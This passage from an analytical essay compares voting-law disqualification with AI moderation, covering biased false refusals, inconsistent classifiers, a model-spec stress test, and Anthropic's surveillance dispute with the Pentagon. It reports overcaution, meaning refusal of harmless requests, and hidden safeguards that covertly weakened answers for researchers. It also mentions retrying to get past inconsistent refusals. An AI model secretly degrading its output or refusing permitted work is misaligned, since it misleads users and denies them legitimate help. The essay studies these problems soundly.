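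Vague wording is a more plausible cause of bias in the dialect research. A labeller with no definition of "offensive" has to rely on how a tweet sounds to her, and a dialect she does not speak may sound rude. Sap's experiment is direct evidence that what labellers are told affects their labels, but the labellers received information about the dialect, not a definition of "offensive". A definition might have helped less than that information did.

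The abortion survey is harder to classify. Many policies restrict sexual content involving minors, and a model that learned such a rule loosely might refuse to handle a 16-year-old's answers about abortion. But that would not explain the extra refusals for very religious women. The 8-point gap between Gemma's Black and white users is also hard to attribute to wording, since the requests were mostly neutral sentences from Wikipedia.

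Training data alone could have produced every gap described here, so the gaps may remain even if a company makes its policy more precise. Clearer wording would help mainly if the company also used it to relabel its training examples and retrained the model.

### How a small gap grows

A small gap in false refusal rates can become a large gap in account restrictions when a company counts flags against an account. Suppose everyone sends 50 harmless requests, a classifier wrongly flags 1% of those from group A and 3% of those from group B, and the company restricts any account with three or more flags. If the errors are independent, the company would restrict about 1.4% of accounts in group A and 19% in group B.

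If *f* is the false-flag rate, the chance of at least three flags is one minus the chances of getting none, one or two:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>50</sup> − 50*f*(1 − *f*)<sup>49</sup> − 1,225*f*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *f*)<sup>48</sup>.

The chance that the company restricts an account is about 1.4% for a member of group A and 18.9% for a member of group B. The company is nearly fourteen times as likely to restrict an account in B, even though the classifier is three times as likely to flag a request from B.

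The gap grows because an account needs three flags to reach the limit. When flags are rare, the chance of getting three is roughly proportional to the cube of *f*, so tripling *f* can multiply that chance by as much as 27. The effect fades for heavy users because almost all of them eventually reach three flags.

| Harmless requests sent | A restricted | B restricted | B's chance divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
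| 10 | 0.011% | 0.28% | 24 |
| 50 | 1.4% | 18.9% | 14 |
| 500 | 88% | Over 99.9% | 1.1 |

The calculation again assumes that flags are independent, which is unlikely. For instance, Haq and Saldías warn that a chatbot that remembers a user's stated identity could carry the effect of a biography from one conversation to the next.

Suppose instead that nine-tenths of each group are never flagged and the remaining tenth get all the flags. The average rates are still 1% and 3%, but the rate for that tenth is 10% in A and 30% in B. After 50 requests, the company would restrict about 8.9% of A and 10% of B. The gap between the groups nearly disappears, but more than six times as many people in A lose access as before. Two companies with identical false-flag rates could therefore treat their users very differently, and they would need to count flags by account as well as by request to find out.

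## The same rule read differently by models and companies

Two companies that count flags in the same way may still flag different messages. In 1972, a Californian with a murder conviction could register to vote in some counties but not in others. Similarly, an AI system may block or allow the same sentence depending on which company built it, how its training happened to start, or how many times the user has asked. Vague rules could explain some of these differences, but researchers have also found inconsistency that the wording of the rule cannot have caused.

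### One sentence, seven systems

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems that developers can use to detect hate speech. Two were dedicated moderation services, one from OpenAI and one from Mistral. Four were general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and the last was Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity.

They assembled about 958,000 hateful sentences from standard parts. Each sentence named one of 125 groups and attached a hateful phrase to it, and most ended with a call to exclude or harm the group. They used the same 7,668 sentences for every group, changing only the group's name, so that each system's scores could be compared between groups. They tested for false alarms with about 379,000 more sentences that were positive or neutral.

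The average score for the hateful sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The table gives the averages for two of the groups in six of the systems.

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
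| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

Mistral's service gave the highest scores for both groups, but the order of the other services differed between the groups. OpenAI's service gave the lowest average for "woke people" and the second highest for Christians. A company could make either service stricter or more lenient by moving its threshold, but that would not make the services' scores match for both groups.

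Scores varied most for sentences about groups defined by education, social class or interests, such as animal rights activists, and least for those about sexual orientation, gender and race. This may be because companies' bans on hate often name race or religion but seldom make clear whether insulting people who left school early counts as hate.

The scores are not on a common scale, which limits what the averages can show. OpenAI's service appeared to flag a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so OpenAI's would flag a sentence scored 0.5 and Mistral's would not. Fasching and Lelkes therefore also looked at the systems' yes-or-no decisions, and found that the general models applied different cut-offs to different groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o classed nearly every sentence containing the worst anti-Black slur as hate speech, whatever score they had given it. Mistral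 Large required a higher score to class such sentences as hate speech than it did for sentences about Christians, although it often declined to score sentences with slurs at all.

The friendly sentences showed that moderation services differ on what counts as hate. Mistral's service gave positive remarks about members of the Ku Klux Klan scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them about 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false alarms, but praise for the Klan is not obviously harmless. Either result is consistent with a ban on "hate" that doesn't define the word.

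Fasching and Lelkes gave the general models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see how each would interpret the term. Their experiment therefore comes close to testing an undefined term, but it cannot show how much a definition would have helped. The sentences were also artificial and in English, and the models date from 2024. Other researchers have found similar disagreement, and *xList-Hate* (2026) concludes from their work that language models do not share a single, stable notion of hate speech.

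### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

Classifiers can give different results for the same input even when engineers train them on the same labeled examples. Training usually starts from random values, which the computer generates from a number called the random seed. The choice of seed is arbitrary, but two seeds can produce classifiers that are equally accurate on average and make different mistakes.

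For example, suppose two classifiers each label 1,000 messages and get 900 right. They agree on every message if they make the same 100 mistakes, but disagree on 200 if their mistakes don't overlap. With ten such classifiers, the mistakes could be spread so that at least one classifier disagrees with the others on every message, even though each is 90% accurate.

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained classifiers for toxic text, changing only the random seed. The decision on about 30% of the texts could change from one version to another. These arbitrary decisions were more common for text on LGBTQ topics than for text labelled as hostile to women or to men. The versions sometimes gave different decisions on texts that the human labellers had all agreed on, so ambiguous text does not explain every difference.

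The 30% figure should not be applied to current systems. Gomez and colleagues used small language models that are now old, and the share of texts with any disagreement tends to rise with the number of versions compared. The finding matters more as a warning that this kind of inconsistency has causes that a precise rule and perfect labels would not remove.

Users can also almost never discover this inconsistency. Someone in California could learn that the next county registered people with the same conviction. But a company normally deploys only one version of its classifier, so a user whose message it blocks can't tell that a version with a different seed would have allowed it.

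### Asking the same model again

Sometimes a single model gives both answers. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, gave image models from OpenAI and Google 1,002 computer-generated faces and asked them to make each person look Hispanic, Black, white or Asian, and gay or straight. They repeated each of the eight requests per face up to five times under identical conditions.

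OpenAI's model often refused a request on one attempt and carried it out on another. After five tries, it was still refusing between 17% and 30% of requests, depending on which of three image collections the face came from. Google's model refused 5 of 8,016 requests. It was also more consistent, but it refused too few requests to vary much.

Both companies' models date from 2025, and the main tests ran from mid-December to early January. Datta and colleagues informally repeated some of the tests as late as August 2026 and saw the same pattern.

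OpenAI's model refused requests containing the word "gay" more often than those containing "straight", and requests for Asian and Hispanic identities more often than those for Black or white ones. The largest gap involved criminal records. The model refused 79.3% of requests to make someone look Black and as if they had a criminal record, but only 17.3% of requests to make someone look Black and as if they had no record. Datta and colleagues then reworded the criminal record request to rule out mugshots, signs and text, and the two models complied more than 97% of the time.

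Many of these refusals were defensible. An image model can make a face "look gay" only by drawing on stereotypes, and OpenAI's model gave that as a reason for some refusals. A designer with an innocent purpose might disagree with them. Either reading of a rule against stereotyping is reasonable, but a model that alternates between the two does not apply the rule consistently.

Inconsistent refusals also favour people who keep asking. If a model refuses a request 60% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks once has a 40% chance of success, and someone who asks five times has a 92% chance. A determined abuser is therefore more likely to get an answer than a person who takes the first refusal as the rule and stops asking.

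### Testing a written specification

None of these experiments tested whether the text of a rule was at fault. The most direct attempt to test this is *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI companies Anthropic and Thinking Machines and at a research organisation. It examines OpenAI's model specification, a detailed document on how the company's models, rather than their users, should behave.

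The researchers started with a list of more than 3,000 values and had AI models write requests that brought two of them into conflict. In one, a manager preparing for a board meeting wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. A model has to choose between doing as the manager asks and giving sound business advice.

Twelve models from four companies answered about 300,000 such requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured how much the models disagreed. They disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

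Three judge models then read OpenAI's specification and decided by majority whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. Zhang and colleagues looked for requests where all five failed. If the rules are clear and the five answers differ widely, at least one should be acceptable, so when all five fail, the rules may conflict or leave no acceptable answer.

| Requests tested (1,000 of each kind) | At least one model failed | All five failed |
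|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five models were 3.3 times as likely to fail on requests where the twelve models disagreed strongly, and 4.6 times as likely where OpenAI's own models disagreed strongly. The failure rate was 9.7% on the requests with the most disagreement among OpenAI's models, more than 13 times the 0.7% rate on those with the least.

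The link between disagreement and failure is strong in relative terms, but disagreement is a weak test of any one request. Even where disagreement was greatest, fewer than 10% of requests made all five models fail. The multiples are also rough, since a rate of 1.1% is only about 11 requests in 1,000. Disagreement is therefore a good guide to which rules a company should reread, but it does not prove that a rule is faulty.

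Zhang and colleagues did find faults in the specification when they read individual cases. It required models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid helping with harm. For some questions with both dangerous and legitimate uses, either answering or refusing broke one of these principles. Other wording was open to different readings. The specification required "an objective point of view", and two models gave opposite but reasonable advice on whether to charge less in poorer regions.

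The judges also disagreed with one another. Any two gave the same verdict on between 68% and 77% of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. One answer outlined a home-schooling science course that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 judged that the answer complied because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omissions made it inaccurate. The researchers checked such cases and attributed most of the disagreement to different interpretations rather than oversights.

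This is newer evidence of the kind of disagreement Gomez and colleagues found, from much more capable models that were all given the full rules. It also weakens the main result, because the failures in the table depend on those same judges. If one judge's objection had been enough to count as a failure, all five models would have failed on 49.4% of the high-disagreement requests instead of 9.7%.

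The disagreement and the failures could also have arisen because the questions were hard, however well OpenAI had written its specification. The researchers chose requests that forced a conflict, and they did not test whether rewriting a rule and retraining a model would reduce the disagreement. They also did not compare groups of users, so the results cannot show which users an unclear rule harms.

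Models can also agree with each other and still depart from the specification, which a company would miss if it looked only for disagreement. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification stated that no topic was off limits.

Some disagreements had nothing to do with the text of the rule. Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus refused a student's request for a study plan in synthetic biology, but its Claude 4 Sonnet did not. Anthropic had added a classifier for biological risks to Opus.

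### The argument over "domestic surveillance"

In September 2025, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported anonymous complaints from two senior Trump administration officials about Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement because the policy prohibited surveillance. The restriction affected work for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

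The officials worried that Anthropic used vague terms so that it could interpret its rules broadly, and that it enforced them selectively for political reasons. The complaint about vagueness had substance, because the policy did not define "domestic surveillance" in law enforcement. On selective enforcement, the article gives no example of Anthropic approving a similar request from a customer it preferred. Anthropic declined to comment.

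Albergotti contrasted the policy with OpenAI's, which banned "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" and so seemed to permit monitoring that the law allows. An agency with a warrant can apply that wording more easily. But if "unauthorized" means unlawful, the ban adds no limit beyond what the law already sets.

The same choice divided Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The department used Claude under a special policy that permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to replace every restriction with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up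 most of the restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

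Amodei refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth announced the designation the same day.

### What each side meant

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* gave a different reason for each exception. The company considered mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, and it did not think current models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. To its knowledge, neither exception had affected any government mission. Amodei had told the department that surveillance laws did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, supported Anthropic with a brief on how much data the government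 collects and the dangers of applying AI to it.

The government held that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

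Anthropic and the department could disagree about the exception only if some lawful activity might count as mass surveillance. If mass surveillance were always illegal, as Parnell suggested, a contract for all lawful uses would already exclude it, and Anthropic's exception would not restrict the department further. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, a column on the legal site Lawfare, explains that some lawful activity might count, since "mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law. Filming everyone who approaches the Pentagon and matching their faces to images of known terrorists is lawful, and so is filming traffic from aircraft, but collecting Americans' communications in bulk without warrants is not.

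Wittes supported Anthropic's lawsuit but thought its red lines needed "some refinement". He asked whether the ban covered only collecting data or also analysing data that others had collected, and whether it would stop Claude from studying vaccination patterns. He proposed limiting it to covert collection of bulk data on large numbers of Americans without a warrant or other legal process. His version would cover satellite images and purchase records as well as communications, but not the analysis of data the government already held.

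Wittes's definition would settle many cases, but it would allow some of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. Suppose an agency already holds location records from a million phones and asks Claude to list everyone who attended a protest. His rule would allow this because the agency would use Claude only for analysis. Yet much of what AI adds to surveillance is the ability to find patterns in more data than people could read.

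He found "lethal autonomous warfare" less urgent but also unclear, since governments have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Amodei had described fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involved. Wittes asked whether that would cover a missile-defense system, which targets missiles but can kill people with falling debris.

A better definition might not have saved the contract. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued by the same court in March, summarised the department's view that it, not a private company, must decide what is safe for its AI tools to do. Even a precise ban would have left part of that decision with Anthropic.

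### The lawsuits and the position now

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the first law. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier. She noted that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat.

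The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government under the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The judges applied different statutes, but they also saw the risk differently.

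On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argues the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Both lawsuits concern how the government responded to Anthropic's restrictions, so neither is likely to settle what "mass surveillance" means.

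Unlike a refused voter or an ordinary user, the government could bargain over the rules. It had an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, other suppliers, and the power to exclude the company from defence work. Before the talks failed, this leverage had gained it a looser policy than the public's and an offer to drop most of the remaining limits. The government also wanted no company restrictions on lawful uses, so it had reason to object to a clear ban as much as a vague one.

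The disputed clause also worked differently from the filters that block ordinary messages. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The government came closest to an ordinary user's experience in 2025, when the public version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work. A biologist with a personal subscription who met the same refusals would have to apply for adjusted safeguards or go without.

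## Where the comparison between voting law and AI enforcement fails

Registrars and classifiers both apply broad bans to individual cases, but the voting cases could be a poor guide to AI. States took away a constitutional right because of something a person had already done, and some did so to exclude a race, whereas an AI company declines to answer a question and has reasons for caution that no registrar had. How much these differences matter depends on whether the company blocks one message or closes an account, and on whether the message concerns a weapon or a joke.

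### Purpose

The conventions of 1890 and 1901 set out to keep Black citizens from voting, and their presidents said so openly. Nobody has produced comparable evidence of discriminatory intent behind an AI usage policy. Because companies rarely publish their internal debates, this lack of evidence is less informative than it would be for a convention. But the measured gaps do not appear to reflect hostile drafting either, since uneven training data could have produced them.

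American law uses a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) to distinguish a hostile purpose from a known side effect. Massachusetts considered qualified veterans for civil service jobs before anyone else. Helen Feeney, a state employee, passed several exams for better jobs but ranked below male veterans with lower scores. Female veterans also qualified for the preference, but more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. *Discriminatory Impact and Intent Under the Equal Protection Clause* (Weinzweig, 1983) describes *Feeney* as the first sex discrimination case under that clause to directly address the unequal effect of a neutral law.

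Legislators must have known whom the preference would favour, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two. The Court held that discriminatory purpose means a decision-maker "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, and not merely "in spite of" it.

The word "reaffirmed" matters for software because a company that learns of a gap in error rates and keeps its filter has made a new decision. Suppose an internal test finds that a filter wrongly blocks 4% of harmless messages in African American English and 1% of those in standard English. If the only available replacement would miss twice as many threats, the company can keep the old filter in spite of the gap. Keeping it is much harder to explain if a replacement catches just as many threats, costs no more and halves the gap. But a judge applying *Feeney* could treat that choice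 as evidence of purpose but not as proof, since indifference or inertia would also explain it.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Feeney*, would have required the state to prove that sex had played no part. He stressed that the effect was lopsided and that other ways of rewarding veterans would have harmed women less. His approach would suit the second filter better, because only the company knows why it rejected the replacement. *Feeney* also sets only the minimum for a constitutional violation, which is a low standard for good conduct. A manager who knows about a gap and could easily close it is responsible for it, whether or not she wanted it.

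The difference in purpose rules out treating an AI company as a successor to the Alabama convention. It weakens the comparison with California much less, because clerks there disagreed about murder and drug-selling without any evident wish to exclude anyone.

### What the person loses

Someone whom a registrar turns away has nowhere else to vote, while someone whom a chatbot refuses can try a rival, run a downloaded model or use a library. The law also treats the two refusals differently. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a "State" to deny anyone equal protection or due process, and since 1883 the Supreme Court has held that it does not apply to purely private conduct. Under this state-action rule, a user cannot sue Google under the Constitution for having a vague ban on hate speech. In 2020 a federal appeals court applied the rule to Google's YouTube when a conservative media group complained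 that the site had restricted the group's videos.

Voting law produced one of the best-known exceptions to the rule that constitutional limits generally apply only to governments. In Fort Bend County, Texas, a private club of white voters called the Jaybird Association held its own vote before each Democratic primary, and its winners almost always took office. The Supreme Court ruled in *Terry v. Adams* (1953) that the club's vote violated the Fifteenth Amendment because in practice it decided the public election. But the Court has since kept such exceptions narrow. In 2019 it held that running a service for the public makes a private company a state actor only if governments have traditionally and exclusively provided that service, which is not true of answering questions or storing email.

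An account closure is therefore more serious for the user, but the constitutional answer is the same. Someone who loses a whole Google account would have to rely on her contract, consumer law or a civil rights statute. One such statute, from 1866, forbids race discrimination in private contracts. It covers only intentional discrimination, so it would not help someone who lost her account because of a filter's unintended bias.

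Switching to a rival service also helps less if its filter makes the same mistakes. Researchers found bias against African American English in all five collections of tweets they tested, so a speaker of the dialect could run into the same error at several companies. But Fasching and Lelkes found wide disagreement between commercial systems, which suggests that a second company will often accept what the first has blocked.

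The constitutional answer changes when a public body uses the model. If a state benefits office uses a chatbot to screen applications and the chatbot declines to process one, the office is responsible for the result. In 2017 a federal court in Houston let teachers pursue a due process claim against their school district, which had rated them using a private company's secret formula they could not check. A vagueness or due process objection could succeed against the benefits office, but an equal protection claim would still require proof of discriminatory purpose, which was missing in Feeney.

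A government can also influence a private company's filter. In 2026 the United States imposed export controls that affected two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a technique for getting round their safeguards. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the models returned by 1 July, and Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". Courts usually hold the government responsible for a private decision only when officials coerced or strongly encouraged that particular decision. Pressure to stop one technique is not the same as an order to refuse an innocent programmer, so a programmer whom the new classifier blocked by mistake would probably lose a constitutional claim.

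### Past convictions and present requests

The voting rule disqualified people for a past act, often for life, while an AI filter mostly responds to the current message. Treva Thompson could not change her theft conviction, but a nurse who is refused an answer about a lethal dose of painkiller can explain that she works on a ward and may then get one.

But companies also judge users by their past when they count flags against an account, because earlier messages then affect whether the user can send more. These flags are less reliable than the state's record of convictions. A felony conviction requires a guilty plea or proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant has a right to a lawyer, while a flag may require only a classifier score of, say, 0.83.

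Status also matters, in a different way, for people whose work resembles misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which passes some queries to a weaker model. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

Security researchers outside the favoured group complained within two days of the launch. cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026) reports that Fable 5 flagged harmless requests, such as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a longtime security specialist, said that asking for secure code could trigger the safeguards, but he thought it better to start too strict and loosen later. Researchers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for fewer restrictions, and OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted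 Access for Cyber.

Programmes that give vetted professionals access to restricted content are easier to defend than disenfranchisement. They add access for some people instead of taking it from others, and defending a power grid is a better reason to be shown how an attack works than having a clean record is to be allowed to vote. But a student or freelancer may have the same good reason and no employer to vouch for her. A speaker of a disfavoured dialect is in an even worse position, because rewording her request means giving up her usual way of writing.

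### Many officials and one system

Much of the trouble in California and Alabama arose because 58 counties and 67 boards, respectively, made the same decision separately. A company can run the same classifier on every message, which removes differences between offices, though some models' results still vary randomly. But a single classifier can also repeat the same mistake across all messages.

Suppose 60 registrars each receive 1,000 applications that depend on the same unclear phrase, and each registrar has an independent 10% chance of misreading it and wrongly refusing all 1,000. On average, six registrars will misread it, causing 6,000 wrongful refusals. If one system handles all 60,000 applications with the same 10% chance of misreading the phrase, the average is still 6,000, but there is a 90% chance of no wrongful refusals and a 10% chance of 60,000. The chance that all 60 registrars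 misread the phrase is 1 in 10<sup>60</sup>.

A mistake by one county's registrar is also easier to notice than one by a single AI system, because people in other counties get the right answer. The AI system repeats its mistake everywhere, so if it misinterprets a dialect, everyone who writes to it in that dialect is at risk.

Errors that let requests through also spread widely. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin 2026) describes an 11-month period in which Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. A registrar who forgot a rule for that long would have affected only one county.

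Central control also makes repairs faster. Alabama took 21 years to replace "moral turpitude" with a list. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and by 7 August had cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The size of the cut implies that Anthropic had come to see most of those blocks as unnecessary. But the update still barred work in virology and toxicology, so a toxicologist with a harmless question may have gained nothing from it.

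Voting law was not always decentralised, either. Mississippi's attorney general issued an opinion that read "theft" to include armed robbery, which gave every county the same doubtful interpretation. Because it applied statewide, the opinion is a closer precedent for an AI classifier than anything in California.

### Reasons, appeals and tests

Judges publish their reasons, so later courts can build on them. In *Otsuka*, Mosk explained why a pacifist could vote and Burke explained his objections to Mosk's test, and later courts could draw on either opinion. A classifier's score, such as 0.83, contains no reasoning that anyone could dispute. A chatbot can explain its refusal, but that explanation may not describe what caused the refusal. If a reviewer reverses the decision, the next user with a similar message benefits only if engineers also change the system.

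This contrast makes voting law look better than it was, because few applicants ever reached a judge and registrars often gave no reasons. An ordinary applicant's experience was therefore fairly similar to that of a user who sees only that a filter has blocked her.

A classifier is far easier to test for unequal treatment than voting law is, because a tester can send it thousands of pairs of harmless messages that differ only in the name of a group or in the dialect. Suppose a filter treats both versions alike in 9,700 of 10,000 pairs, blocks only the version about group A in 240, and blocks only the version about group B in 60. Its block rate is then 1.8 percentage points higher for messages about group A. If the group made no difference, the 300 mismatched pairs should split roughly 150 to 150, with a standard deviation of about nine in the count for each group. A split of 240 to 60 is about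 ten standard deviations from that, so chance is not a realistic explanation.

Nobody could have tested a registrar this way. Duncan James, the district attorney in Mendocino County, decided far too few cases for such a test. A researcher could send matched letters to many officials and measure their average bias, but could not send 10,000 applications to one official without that official noticing. The classifier does not get tired or suspicious, and engineers can repeat the whole test after every update.

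Matched tests can miss a fault in the category itself, though, as Alabama's section 182 shows. If a tester had sent the impartial registrars Vance described applications with identical convictions and changed only the applicant's race, the test would have found no gap, because the bias lay in the choice of crimes. Similarly, a ban on every description of a sex act could pass a test that swaps one group's name for another's and still shut out sexual-health educators of every background. Finding that fault requires asking what content the category covers and who needs it.

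Access also limits these tests, because outsiders can query only the systems a company allows, and sending thousands of borderline messages may look like attempted misuse. A user who has lost her account needs to know what happened in her own case, which an average gap of 1.8 points cannot show.

### Evasion

Voting law has little need to keep its list of disqualifying crimes secret, because no one can change an old conviction to keep it off the list. AI users can read the rules first and then write their requests to get around them. If OpenAI defined "scaled" campaigning as more than 100 recipients, a campaign could send its emails in batches of 99. If a company published the phrases that raise a biology classifier's score, someone trying to make a weapon would avoid them.

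This argument for secrecy resembles an older one about criminal law. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), Meir Dan-Cohen distinguishes rules that guide the public from rules that guide the officials who judge the public's conduct. He took the idea from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who treated "Let no man steal" as one law and the instruction to a judge to hang convicted thieves as another. Dan-Cohen argues that whether the two kinds of rules should match is a question of policy, though people usually assume that they must.

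To separate them, he imagines the public and the officials in two soundproof rooms, a condition he calls "acoustic separation". Lawmakers can then send each room a different message. His example is duress, when someone commits a crime under threat. Excusing the crime seems fair, because the judge might have given in too. But if people know about the excuse, some may give in more easily. With soundproof rooms, lawmakers could tell the public never to commit the crime and tell judges to be merciful. Real societies have partial separation, since most people know far less than officials about how officials decide.

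In Dan-Cohen's terms, a usage policy is a conduct rule, while the internal guidance and the threshold are decision rules. Companies usually publish the policy but not the guidance or the threshold, so the separation between the two kinds of rule is considerable. Companies have a reasonable case for withholding decision rules where disclosure would mainly help people avoid detection.

Secrecy in the duress example is easy to accept because the hidden rule is more lenient than the public one. Dan-Cohen observes that people are unlikely to complain about escaping a punishment they expected. Users are likewise unlikely to complain if a company quietly overlooks a first offence. But they have reason to complain if a filter refuses what the policy allows, because they relied on the published rule and the hidden one was harsher.

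Claude Fable 5 launched with safeguards that invisibly reduced the model's abilities for people developing frontier AI, such as those working on training pipelines or chip designs, according to *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (The News International, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis was among the critics who called this "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised two days after the launch, and *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reported that it had reversed the policy. Because the safeguards were hidden, researchers could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best work, whereas an open refusal would at least have let them switch to another tool.

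Secrecy may also fail against the people it is meant to stop. Dan-Cohen concedes in a footnote that the public might guess the officials' rules from patterns of outcomes. That could take years with court decisions, but a determined chatbot user can try hundreds of wordings in an afternoon. Companies can make this harder by watching for repeated attempts, which is a good reason to count flags by account despite the risks to innocent users.

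The risk of evasion is therefore a reason to hide how a filter detects misuse, but only a weak reason to hide what the policy forbids. A clear rule about love scenes helps a novelist a good deal, and stating that nerve agents are off limits gives no useful information to someone who wants one. Exact numerical limits are an intermediate case, because they help honest and evasive campaign workers equally.

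### The cost of a mistake

If Anna Reynolds was disqualified when she voted in 2008 and 2012, she cast one improper ballot each time, among about two million in Alabama. Wrongly admitting or wrongly refusing many voters could swing a close election. For a single applicant, wrongly accepting her is hard to call worse than wrongly taking away her vote. A mistake about a weapons request to an AI system could be many orders of magnitude worse than either.

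A simple calculation shows how much this should affect a filter. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *H* the harm done by answering a harmful request, and *R* the harm done by refusing a harmless one. Answering has an expected cost of *pH*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. Refusing is the better choice when

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *H*).

| Harm of a wrong answer, compared with a wrong refusal | Refuse when the chance of harm is above |
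|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times as great | 17% |
| 100 times as great | 1% |
| 10,000 times as great | 0.01% |

In the last row, a company would be right to refuse even if 999 of every 1,000 people who sent such a request were innocent, so a high rate of false refusals doesn't prove that the filter is badly set. The company can also lower *R*. When Fable 5's safeguards trigger, the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of nothing, which makes a wrong block less harmful and a stricter filter easier to defend. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. But that average covers all users, and a security researcher may trigger the safeguards every day.

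Recent cases show how uncertain *p* can be. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) summarises a report on biological misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026. Over 30 days, the company identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity. The people in its case studies were working scientists, and Anthropic could not be certain whether they meant harm. In one case, described in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026), its systems blocked help with a grant application for altering the chikungunya virus in ways that affected how it spreads and escapes immunity. The applicant might have been an ordinary virologist. However, users in the case studies had evaded regional restrictions and disguised their purposes, which is better evidence of risk than the subject of their research alone.

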